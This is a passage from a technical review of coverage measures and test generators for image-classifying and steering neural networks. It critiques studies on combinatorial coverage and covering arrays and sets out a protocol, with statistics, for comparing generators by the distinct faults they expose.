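The set contains three of the 16 possible pairs, so its 2-way coverage is 19%. Image 2 adds nothing because image 1 already covers AC. The 1-way coverage is 75%, since six of the eight single intervals occur.

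The decoder can generate images to fill gaps in coverage. In an example by Dola and colleagues, three images of simple shapes cover 11 of 20 single intervals, and two decoded images cover the other nine.

### Does the figure rise when new features appear?

Dola and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a collection of 737,280 small images of white shapes on a black background. The images vary in five known features (shape, size, rotation and two position coordinates), so researchers can control which feature values a test set contains. Dola and colleagues compared adding images that had a new feature value with adding about nine times as many images that didn't.

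A set with only two of the six sizes had a median 3-way coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. The smaller, more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. This is good evidence because the larger addition would have had the larger effect if coverage mostly reflected the number of images.

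Only for rotation was there no sign that new values mattered more than extra images. This is probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so many of the "new" rotations produced images already in the set. That result doesn't count against the measure. A bigger limitation is that dSprites was an easy case, with five features chosen to vary independently and nothing in the background.

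On ordinary datasets, combinatorial coverage depends on the autoencoder used to measure it. Dola and colleagues trained four autoencoders on the same clothing pictures and found between 4 and 15 useful coordinates, depending on the autoencoder. Dividing each coordinate into 20 intervals gives between 32,000 and 3.6 million 3-way combinations. For CIFAR-10, the range is from 1.3 million to 318 million. The same random sets of test images received clearly different coverage figures from different autoencoders, so two figures are comparable only if they come from the same autoencoder.

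Dola and colleagues also added images from DeepXplore, DeepTest and DLFuzz to existing test sets and recorded how much each measure rose. Their 3-way coverage rose by less than 1% in only five of 25 cases, compared with 19 for strong activation coverage. But they had chosen 20 intervals so that no original test set's coverage would exceed 80%, which guaranteed room for growth. Finer settings might have made some of the neuron measures more responsive too. Even a measure that rises with every new image may not distinguish the images that cause failures.

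### A correlation that had to be close to 1

Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between 3-way coverage and faults, counted as misclassified images. These look far better than the average correlation of 0.09 between neuron coverage and faults in the experiment by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, but the two experimental designs have little in common.

Dola and colleagues divided one latent coordinate into 20 intervals and built a test set for each. The first set contains the real test images in the first interval, and each later set adds the images in the next interval to the previous set. Coverage and failures both rise as the sets grow, so they rank the sets in nearly the same order whether or not coverage is a good measure of test quality. The number of images in each set would also correlate almost perfectly with failures. A repetition on ImageNet has the same problem.

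A fair test would use separate test sets of equal size and group failures by cause, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did. Until someone runs one, the near-perfect correlation is almost no evidence that combinatorial coverage predicts faults.

### Equal budgets on nine networks

A study from the University of Minnesota does limit the number of images. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, define manifold combination coverage, which also divides latent coordinates into sections but counts combinations of all the coordinates at once:

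$$MCC(T) = \frac{\text{number of occupied cells}}{k^{d}}$$

With *d* = 7 coordinates and *k* = 6 sections in each, there are 279,936 cells. Each image covers only one, so 10,000 images could cover at most 3.6% of them. The measure is useful for choosing images, but 100% coverage is hardly a realistic goal.

Byun and colleagues trained three network designs on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the Udacity driving images. For each coverage measure, they went through a large pool of images in the same random order and kept an image only if it raised that measure, up to a fixed limit. They then counted the failures among the chosen images. They also tried an order that started with the images on which the network was least certain.

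They define their score as the share of chosen images that fail, but the printed figures fit another quantity, the share of the pool's failures that the chosen images contain. Random choice scores about 11% on all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks (one figure of 0.011 looks like a misprint). That is what 10,000 images from a pool of about 90,000 would give, however accurate the network is. Read this way, some of the results are:

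| Network | Random choice | Manifold combination, 6 sections | k-multisection, 10 sections | k-multisection, 20 sections | Least certain first, no coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 11.0% | 7.1% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 41.0% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 11.0% | 7.6% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 11.2% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 10.1% | 43.3% |
| Udacity, LeNet | 16.0% | 46.7% | 19.9% | 16.6% | 65.6% |
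| Udacity, ResNet | 17.1% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.1% | 55.7% |

Manifold combination coverage did worse than random choice on the digits, about as well on CIFAR-10, and two to four times as well on the driving images. The driving pool came from different recordings than the training data, and Byun and colleagues suggest that measures rewarding novelty do well in that situation. Testers of driving networks also care most about that situation.

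Settings mattered almost as much as the dataset. With five sections instead of six, the score on the Udacity LeNet fell from 46.7% to 34.5%. Plain neuron coverage did badly on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, scoring under 4%, mainly because it stopped early. After a small number of images, hardly any remaining image activated a new neuron, though the images it chose before then often failed.

Sorting by the network's uncertainty alone found the most failures on all nine networks, and adding a coverage measure always lowered the count. However, driving images chosen by manifold combination coverage matched the training data's mix of steering angles better than random ones did (about 0.80 versus 0.64 similarity, where 1 is identical). A tester who wants a balanced set therefore has a better reason to use coverage than one who wants as many failures as possible.

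### Predicting the effect of several transformations

Pairwise testing assumes that a network's behaviour under two transformations reveals most of what happens under three or four. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tests a version of this assumption. Its tool applies each transformation alone and every pair at five strengths, measures the network's accuracy each time, and uses these results to predict the accuracy for larger combinations.

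If transformations acted independently, multiplication would be enough. Suppose accuracy is 0.9 with more contrast and 0.8 with a larger scale. The expected accuracy with both is 0.72. If the network instead gets 0.66 on 1,000 images, the gap in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.66 - 0.72}{\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 1000}} \approx -4.2$$

which is too large to be chance, so the two transformations interact. TestifAI's version adds up the squares of such gaps over many combinations.

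The multiplication rule is flawed because it counts the network's ordinary mistakes once for each transformation. The object detector YOLOv11, one of the tested networks, is 82.2% accurate on unaltered driving images. If three transformations had no effect, its accuracy would still be 82.2%, but the rule would give 0.822³, or 56%. Dividing the result by the accuracy on unaltered images, once for each transformation after the first, would fix this.

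TestifAI's main predictions don't use the rule. They come from a random forest, which is trained on the results with at most two transformations and can learn interactions directly. With three transformations, 91 combinations are measured and 125 are predicted. Arif and colleagues checked the predictions against full measurements for four image networks and one text network. Over 90% of the errors were within 10 percentage points, but this includes the 91 combinations used for training. In the hardest region, where all three transformations are at least at medium strength and none of the results were used for training, the error in the average reached 10.9 points on one task. Skipping the three-way tests saved 58% of the computation, and stopping each test early raised the saving to between 62% and 83% for the image networks.

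These results support the idea that pairs carry much of the information, at least about average accuracy. They don't show which images fail, which a tester looking for faults would want to know. A network could have the same accuracy under a new combination but fail on different images.

### Failures that a passing suite missed

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) followed individual inputs instead of averages. They studied visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. They altered the pictures in five ways (such as blur and noise) and the questions in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths. This gives 20 altered versions of each picture and 20 of each question, which can be combined in 400 ways. They ran all of these for 1,500 questions on four models, including two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

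Many weaknesses appeared only when alterations were combined. Of the questions that a Qwen model answered correctly under each alteration alone, it got 26% to 29% wrong under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, an average of at most about nine of the 400 tests per affected question.

Testing only the strongest version of each alteration reduces the tests to 25 combinations, but it misses some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25, 11% to 14% failed on other combinations. For example, one model correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred, and also when the question contained characters misread by a scanner. With both changes it answered "brown", although it passed all 25 tests at full strength. Random variation in the answers can't explain most of these failures, because about 90% recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests.

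### What counts as a pair

In this experiment, covering all pairs can take 400 tests or 25, depending on how the tester defines the factors. If the altered picture and the altered question are each one factor with 20 values, covering every pair takes all 400 combinations. If the tester instead lists four factors (kind of picture change, its strength, kind of question change, its strength), 25 tests can cover every pair of values.

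The smaller suite gives a much weaker guarantee because it tests blur together with scanner errors at only one of the 16 combinations of strengths. In the "black" and "brown" case, four of those 16 fail, so an array that picks the strengths at random would have a one-in-four chance of finding the problem. Whether this failure counts as a two-way or a four-way interaction depends on whether the test design uses two factors or four.

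Wan and Wang also compared what different suites find within 25 tests. Here are the results for the Qwen models, with the pairwise coverage of the four factors added for the two suites where it can be calculated:

| Choice of 25 tests | Pairwise coverage | Affected questions found |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise covering array | 100% | 53–57% |
| Strongest versions first | about 38% | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | – | about 80% |

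The 25 tests at full strength contain only 46 of the 121 pairs of values, because they never use a weaker strength. Yet they found more affected questions than tests covering all 121 pairs. This is the clearest evidence against treating *t*-way coverage as a measure of how many failures a suite finds. The evidence comes from one kind of task, and half of the alterations are to text, so the exact figures may not apply to a steering network.

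### Evidence from conventional software

Combinatorial coverage has better support in conventional software. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured 295,624 test suites for open-source programs in 32 scenarios and correlated their scores with the faults they detected. They conclude that value combination coverage, which corresponds to *t*-way coverage, is a valid predictor, though a suite's properties can substantially affect how well a metric works.

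This result may not hold for image networks. A test of a configurable program is defined almost entirely by its settings, so repeating the settings normally gives the same behaviour. In image testing, the settings describe only the changes the tester made to the image. Rotating an image by 6 degrees and brightening it may be harmless on a straight road but cause a large error on a bend, although both images cover the same pair of settings.

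### Scored on its own objective

Each family of generators should win on its own kind of coverage, so neither win says much about faults.

The driving example with four parameters shows the size of this advantage. If each parameter has three strengths and a "no change" value, there are 96 pairs of values. A covering array contains all of them in 16 images. DeepTest's cumulative mode applies one transformation at a time, so no image combines two real transformations. It therefore covers at most 42 of the 96 pairs (44%), no matter how many images it makes or how many mistakes they expose.

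CIT4DNN's lead over SINVAD in latent coverage has the same cause. The pairwise images of Chandrasekaran and colleagues did achieve higher neuron coverage without being designed to, but the comparison was with a DeepTest mode that wasn't designed to increase it either. Byun and colleagues avoided the problem by using each coverage measure only to choose images and then scoring every set on failures.

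### What complete coverage leaves open

Complete coverage refers only to the listed factors and values. The driving experiments, for example, use rotations from 3 to 30 degrees in one direction, so an array can cover every pair of listed values without including a road tilted the other way.

Learned factors have gaps too, and they are harder to notice. For ImageNet, Dola and colleagues trained the autoencoder on images shrunk to 32×32 pixels, but the networks under test receive 224×224 images. Any feature lost in the shrinking can't affect coverage, even if the network relies on it. The filter can also hide gaps. It rejected most of the digit and clothing images that DeepTest had brightened, so a network could fail on all the rejected images without changing the coverage figure.

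Dividing a continuous value into intervals loses further detail. With 20 intervals of equal probability, the last one starts at about 1.64 and has no upper end, so a mildly unusual image at 1.7 covers the same interval as an extreme one at 4. Narrower intervals would separate them but increase the number of combinations. Raising *t* to catch larger interactions increases that number much faster. With 20 intervals and nine coordinates, going from pairs to triples raises it from 14,400 to 672,000.

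The calculation also assumes that the latent coordinates follow a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. In one autoencoder for clothing, real images almost never fall in nine of the 20 intervals of one coordinate, so a set of real images cannot reach 100% coverage, however varied it is. A generator can reach it by decoding points from those intervals, but the resulting images may not look like clothing.

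## How should a fair comparison be run?

A fair comparison gives both test generators the same material and budget, filters their images the same way, and counts the distinct faults each exposes. The protocol below uses a steering network to compare a search guided by neuron coverage with a pairwise covering array.

### The protocol

1. Choose the main outcome before running anything, for example the number of distinct faults found with 1,000 images. Someone who measures ten outcomes and picks one afterwards can usually find one on which the preferred tool wins.
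2. Give every tool the same networks, seed images, transformations and strengths. If only one tool can darken an image, its extra failures may come from the darkness and not from its rule for choosing tests. Take the seeds from many separate recordings, because neighbouring frames of one drive are almost identical. Tune the tools on other seeds, with equal effort for each.
3. Run each tool as its developers intended. A coverage-guided search needs its feedback, and a covering array needs all its rows. The 2021 comparison of DeepTest with pairwise images had neither.
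4. Add a random generator that stacks equally many transformations, since stacking alone can raise coverage. An easy way to build one is to shuffle each column of the covering array separately. Every setting then occurs as often as before and the average number of transformations per image stays the same, but the combinations are random. With 121 tests and two parameters of eleven values each, the shuffled table contains about two thirds of those parameters' pairs on average.
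5. Add a copy of the guided search with its guidance switched off. Instead of keeping the images that activate new neurons, the copy should keep images at random, at the same rate and stage of the run, so that its images accumulate about as many transformations. Any clear difference that remains probably comes from the neuron feedback.
6. Set limits on images, computing time and human labels, and report how much of each the tools used. A guided search runs the network on many images that it discards, so it can look economical in saved images and still be slow. If the tools cannot have equal images and equal time in one run, compare them once at each limit.
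7. Drop every seed on which the network already fails, for all tools, because the transformations did not cause those failures. If the oracle looks for disagreement between networks, subtract the seed's own disagreement.
8. Put all images, including those the network handles correctly, through one validity check that does not use the tested network. The check should not share a generative model with any of the tools either, since it would tend to accept that tool's images.
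9. Have at least two people label a random sample from each tool, including some images that the check rejected. They should see the images in mixed order, without knowing which tool made them or what the network predicted. For a steering network, they can mark the range of angles they consider safe, which shows whether the seed's angle is still right.
10. Count the valid failures, then group them into distinct faults.
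11. Report neuron coverage and *t*-way coverage as descriptions of the tests, not as scores. Count each neuron once over all seeds, and give a figure for each layer. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting by layer, and note that one test set may then lead on one layer and trail on another, which leaves no overall winner.

The agreement figure in step 9 needs a correction for chance. If two people each accept 90% of the images at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> exceeds this chance agreement *p*<sub>e</sub>:

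$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In this case, agreement on 86% of the images gives a kappa of only 0.04/0.18 = 0.22, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

### Counting faults

Every available way of counting faults is approximate. The simplest is to cluster similar failures and count each cluster as one fault, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did. In a comparison, the tester should pool the failures from all tools and cluster them once, since clustering each tool's failures separately might group them differently. For a steering network, the description of each image could include the correct angle and the size and direction of the error instead of the correct and predicted classes.

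The number of clusters depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several settings and chose among them using two quality scores and a manual inspection. A tester comparing tools should report the fault counts at several reasonable settings. The comparison is inconclusive if the tool with the highest count changes with the setting.

Clustering can also favor tools that produce repetitive failures. Isolated failures don't count, so a tool that makes ten near-copies of a rare failure may get credit for a fault, while a tool that finds the same failure once gets none. If a tool's images share a distinctive look, such as a slight blur, they may also form separate clusters for faults that other tools found. People should therefore look at a few images from each cluster.

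Another method is to damage a network deliberately in different ways and count how many damaged versions a test set can distinguish from the original. Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common developer mistakes, to make 101 damaged networks for CIFAR-10 photographs. The ordinary test images detected 44 of them, and images with small adversarial changes that left the original network's predictions intact detected 46. This contradicts the assumption that the adversarial images must be the weaker test set, but a difference of two networks is too small to show that they are stronger.

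With this method, the tester knows how many faults there are, but an artificial mistake, such as a badly chosen training setting, may not resemble the weaknesses that matter on the road. Testers could create a more relevant fault by retraining a steering network without low-sun images, then check which tool exposes it. They would need several trained copies of both the original and the altered network, because two training runs on the same data also produce slightly different networks.

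Few documented real faults are usable in a comparison, although they seem like the best standard. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) analysed 490 faults from five collections and found 305 eligible for their study. Only about 47 of these (15.4%) met their conditions for realism, and their attempts to reproduce the faults succeeded in only 54% of cases. Many documented faults are also mistakes in the program that trains a network. If these lower accuracy on all kinds of input, almost any set of tests would reveal them.

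*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) combines nine real faults, taken from problems that developers posted on Stack Overflow, with artificial ones from DeepCrime. For tools that generate test images, clustering is probably the best main measure because it works on the failures the tools found. Altered networks can then serve as a check.

### Statistics

Images made from the same seed are not independent observations, because if the seed shows a confusing junction, most of its variants may fail for the same reason. A tester with a thousand images from 20 seeds should therefore calculate one result per seed for each tool, then compare the tools seed by seed. This pairing keeps differences in difficulty between seeds from affecting the comparison.

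Searches and random generators give different results from run to run, so each tool needs perhaps ten runs or more, and the tester should average the results for each seed before comparing tools. Combinatorial tests should also be repeated with different covering arrays, because many arrays cover the same pairs. DeepTest's results also depend on the order of the seeds, so each run should shuffle them.

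Suppose the pairwise array finds 3, 1, 4, −1, 2, 0, 5 and 2 more valid failures than the guided search on eight invented seeds, where −1 means one fewer. The average difference is 2 and the standard deviation is 2. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} = 2 \pm 2.36 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt 8} \approx 2 \pm 1.7$$

The data are therefore compatible with an average advantage of about 0.3 to 3.7 failures per seed. This range is more useful than a *p*-value alone, which would show that the difference is unlikely to be zero but not whether it is big enough to matter. Dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences gives a standardized effect size of 1. A simpler effect size is the share of seeds on which the array wins, counting ties as half, here 6.5/8, or 81%.

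Counts of distinct faults need a different calculation because the same fault may appear on several seeds. The tester can draw a new list of seeds at random, allowing repeats, recount each tool's distinct faults on that list, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences between the tools' counts gives an interval. This interval is only rough because a seed drawn twice adds no new faults, so the recounts tend to be low.

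The tester should also plot the number of distinct valid faults found against the budget used. The final totals alone would not show whether one tool found a few faults quickly and then stalled, while the other started slowly and overtook it.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. Four generators each make 50 images from each of 20 seeds, which matches the 50 rows in a complete covering array. A test fails if the predicted steering angle is more than 5 degrees from the driver's. The network already fails on two of the seeds. After the automated check, two people label 100 of each generator's remaining failures and accept those where the image is valid and the driver's angle is still correct for it.

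| | Guided search | Search, guidance off | Pairwise array | Array with shuffled columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pooled neuron coverage | 72% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| Raw failures | 300 | 290 | 180 | 170 |
| Failures from the two bad seeds | −40 | −40 | −35 | −30 |
| Failures the validity check rejects | −110 | −105 | −25 | −30 |
| Failures remaining | 150 | 145 | 120 | 110 |
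| Accepted by people, out of 100 | 60 | 62 | 85 | 80 |
| Estimated valid failures | 90 | 90 | 102 | 88 |
| Distinct faults among accepted images | 4 | 4 | 9 | 8 |

The guided search leads clearly on coverage and raw failures. After the filters, it has 300 − 40 − 110 = 150 failures, of which 60%, or about 90, are valid. The pairwise array has 180 − 35 − 25 = 120, of which 85%, or 102, are valid. The pairwise array therefore finds more valid failures, and its lead is much larger on distinct faults, with nine against the guided search's four.

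The array had more accepted images to group (85 against 60), which could have inflated its group count. If its nine groups contained 20, 15, 12, 10, 9, 8, 5, 4 and 2 images, a random selection of 60 of the 85 images would miss the smallest group about 8% of the time and hardly ever miss the others. The selection would contain 8.9 groups on average, so the extra images would explain almost none of the difference.

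The two control versions show what caused the results. Guidance raised coverage by seven percentage points without finding any more faults. Shuffling the array's columns reduced the number of faults found by only one, so most of the array's advantage over the search does not come from covering every pair. A study without these controls would probably have attributed that advantage to pair coverage.

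The ranking on valid failures could also reverse. If people accepted half of the images that the validity check rejected, the guided search would gain 55 valid failures and the array about 12, putting the search ahead by about 145 to 115. The human sample should therefore include rejected images.

The budget could also change the result. Suppose the search exposed three of its four faults in its first 200 images, while the array exposed only two of its nine. A tester who can run only 200 images should prefer the search.

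### The Graz comparison

*An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li et al., 2023) is the closest real counterpart to this protocol, although it tests emergency braking in a driving simulator rather than an image-based network. It compares three test generators on two versions of a braking system. All three used the same model of vehicles and pedestrians and the same constraints, which excluded impossible scenes such as overlapping cars.

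A pairwise array needed 978 tests, so Klück and colleagues put the same number in each random test set and about 1,000 in each search-based set. Each search started from 40 scenarios and generated new ones from those that came closest to a collision, and each search-based set combined six searches. They made ten sets of each kind and recorded five types of crash, such as hitting the car in front or hitting the first pedestrian head-on.

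| Method | Tests | Pairwise coverage | Failures, system 1 | Crash types, system 1 | Failures, system 2 | Crash types, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, average of ten sets | about 1,000 | 75–76% | 198 | 3.3 | 397 | 3.4 |
| Random, average of ten sets | 978 | 80% | 39 | 2.8 | 34 | 3.1 |
| One pairwise array | 978 | 100% | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| One three-way array | 21,418 | 100% | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

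Among the methods limited to about 1,000 tests, the search had the lowest coverage and by far the most failures, while the pairwise array found more types of crash than the search did on average. Reporting only one of these outcomes would have been misleading. Using the same scene model and including random testing also made the results much easier to interpret.

The main weakness is that Klück and colleagues used only one array of each strength. On the second system, the search found between 109 and 661 failures across its ten sets, so a single run can be very misleading. Even if the pairwise array were no better than random testing, it would have a one-in-eleven chance of beating all ten random sets. Klück and colleagues also report no significance tests or effect sizes.

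They also emphasize in their abstract that combinatorial testing found all five crash types at strength three, but that took about 22 times as many tests as the other methods had. On the first system, one search set found all five types with 1,005 tests, and the ten random sets together found them with 9,780. Results on the second system support combinatorial testing better, because none of the search or random sets produced a head-on collision with the second pedestrian, while the pairwise array produced one and the three-way array produced 286.

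This result also raises a question about the random baseline. If random tests had caused that collision as often as the three-way array did, the 9,780 random tests would have produced about 131 such collisions instead of none. The two methods evidently tested different mixes of scenes, possibly because Klück and colleagues picked every value at random and then threw away impossible combinations. Scenes with few vehicles or pedestrians would rarely survive that step, since all the values for an absent participant have to be blank.

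Crash types are also a crude substitute for faults. Hitting a pedestrian from the front and hitting one from the side may have the same cause, such as braking too late, while two head-on collisions may have different causes.

### HyperNet-Adaptation on newer classifiers

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, tested larger networks than most of the earlier studies. Three of them classify ImageNet photographs, including ViT-L-16, a transformer. Their generator, HyNeA, uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. HyNeA attaches a small trainable network to this model and adjusts its weights separately for each test. It tries to reduce

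$$L = \lVert A - B \rVert_F + CE(\hat y, t)$$

where *A* is the starting image, *B* the altered one, and the first term the pixel distance between them. The second term is small when the tested network's output ŷ favours a chosen wrong class *t*.

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry, which mixes images inside a StyleGAN model, and GIFTbench, which recombines and perturbs the inputs of a diffusion model. All three had the same limit of about 2,700 runs of the tested network per image. Here are the results for WideResNet-50, one of the ImageNet classifiers, with the human judgements for ImageNet as a whole:

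| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that changed the prediction | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Label preserved, according to people | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| Runs of the tested network per image | 25 | 2,498 | 700 |
| Seconds per image | 94 | 109 | 206 |
| Trillions of arithmetic operations per image | 858 | 3,739 | 7,387 |

The table shows why a study should report more than one measure of computational effort. HyNeA needed about 99 times fewer runs of the tested network than Mimicry but took only 13% less time, because each of its steps also passes gradients back through the diffusion model. On a face dataset, HyNeA took about four times as long as Mimicry, although Mimicry changed only 1% of the predictions there.

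Human judgement also matters a great deal, because HyNeA and GIFTbench tie on changed predictions but people judged that far more of HyNeA's images kept their label. If those judgements apply equally to images made for WideResNet-50, HyNeA takes 94/0.787, or about 120 seconds, to produce one failure with a preserved label. Mimicry takes 108.5/(0.82 × 0.287), or about 461 seconds, and GIFTbench takes about 444 seconds.

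These percentages rest on limited human evidence. Eleven people judged one batch of images and nine judged another. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.336, which Weissl and colleagues describe as fair. Each batch had ten images from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and only two from GIFTbench, which supported two of the ten classes. GIFTbench's 46% therefore comes from four images.

The significance test doesn't solve this problem. Weissl and colleagues report *p* = 0.0088 for HyNeA's advantage over GIFTbench in label preservation, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired data. With four pairs of images, this test can't give a *p*-value below 0.0625, so they must have treated people or individual ratings as the units. The result suggests that other people would judge these images similarly, but it is weak evidence of how they would judge new images from GIFTbench.

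The tools also started from different images and, on ImageNet, used different generative models. HyNeA may preserve labels better partly because it had a better image model. The driving task is more informative on this point because HyNeA and GIFTbench used the same pretrained model. HyNeA changed all the detections that Weissl and colleagues counted, and GIFTbench changed 72%, but people did not judge those images.

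Weissl and colleagues replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's, which made the tools' goals more alike but may have weakened Mimicry. They repeated HyNeA with five additional random seeds and found no significant differences between the runs, but did not report the same check for the other tools.

Weissl and colleagues collected ten images per class from each tool, and each tool stopped working on an image once the prediction changed. The study therefore measures the resources needed to produce a fixed number of tests, not how many distinct faults a tool finds as its budget grows. It measures how varied the images look but doesn't group failures by cause. It also doesn't test HyNeA with the guidance switched off. One could do this by adjusting the added network's weights in random directions until the image had changed by the same pixel distance, then counting how often the prediction changed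 while people still saw the original object.
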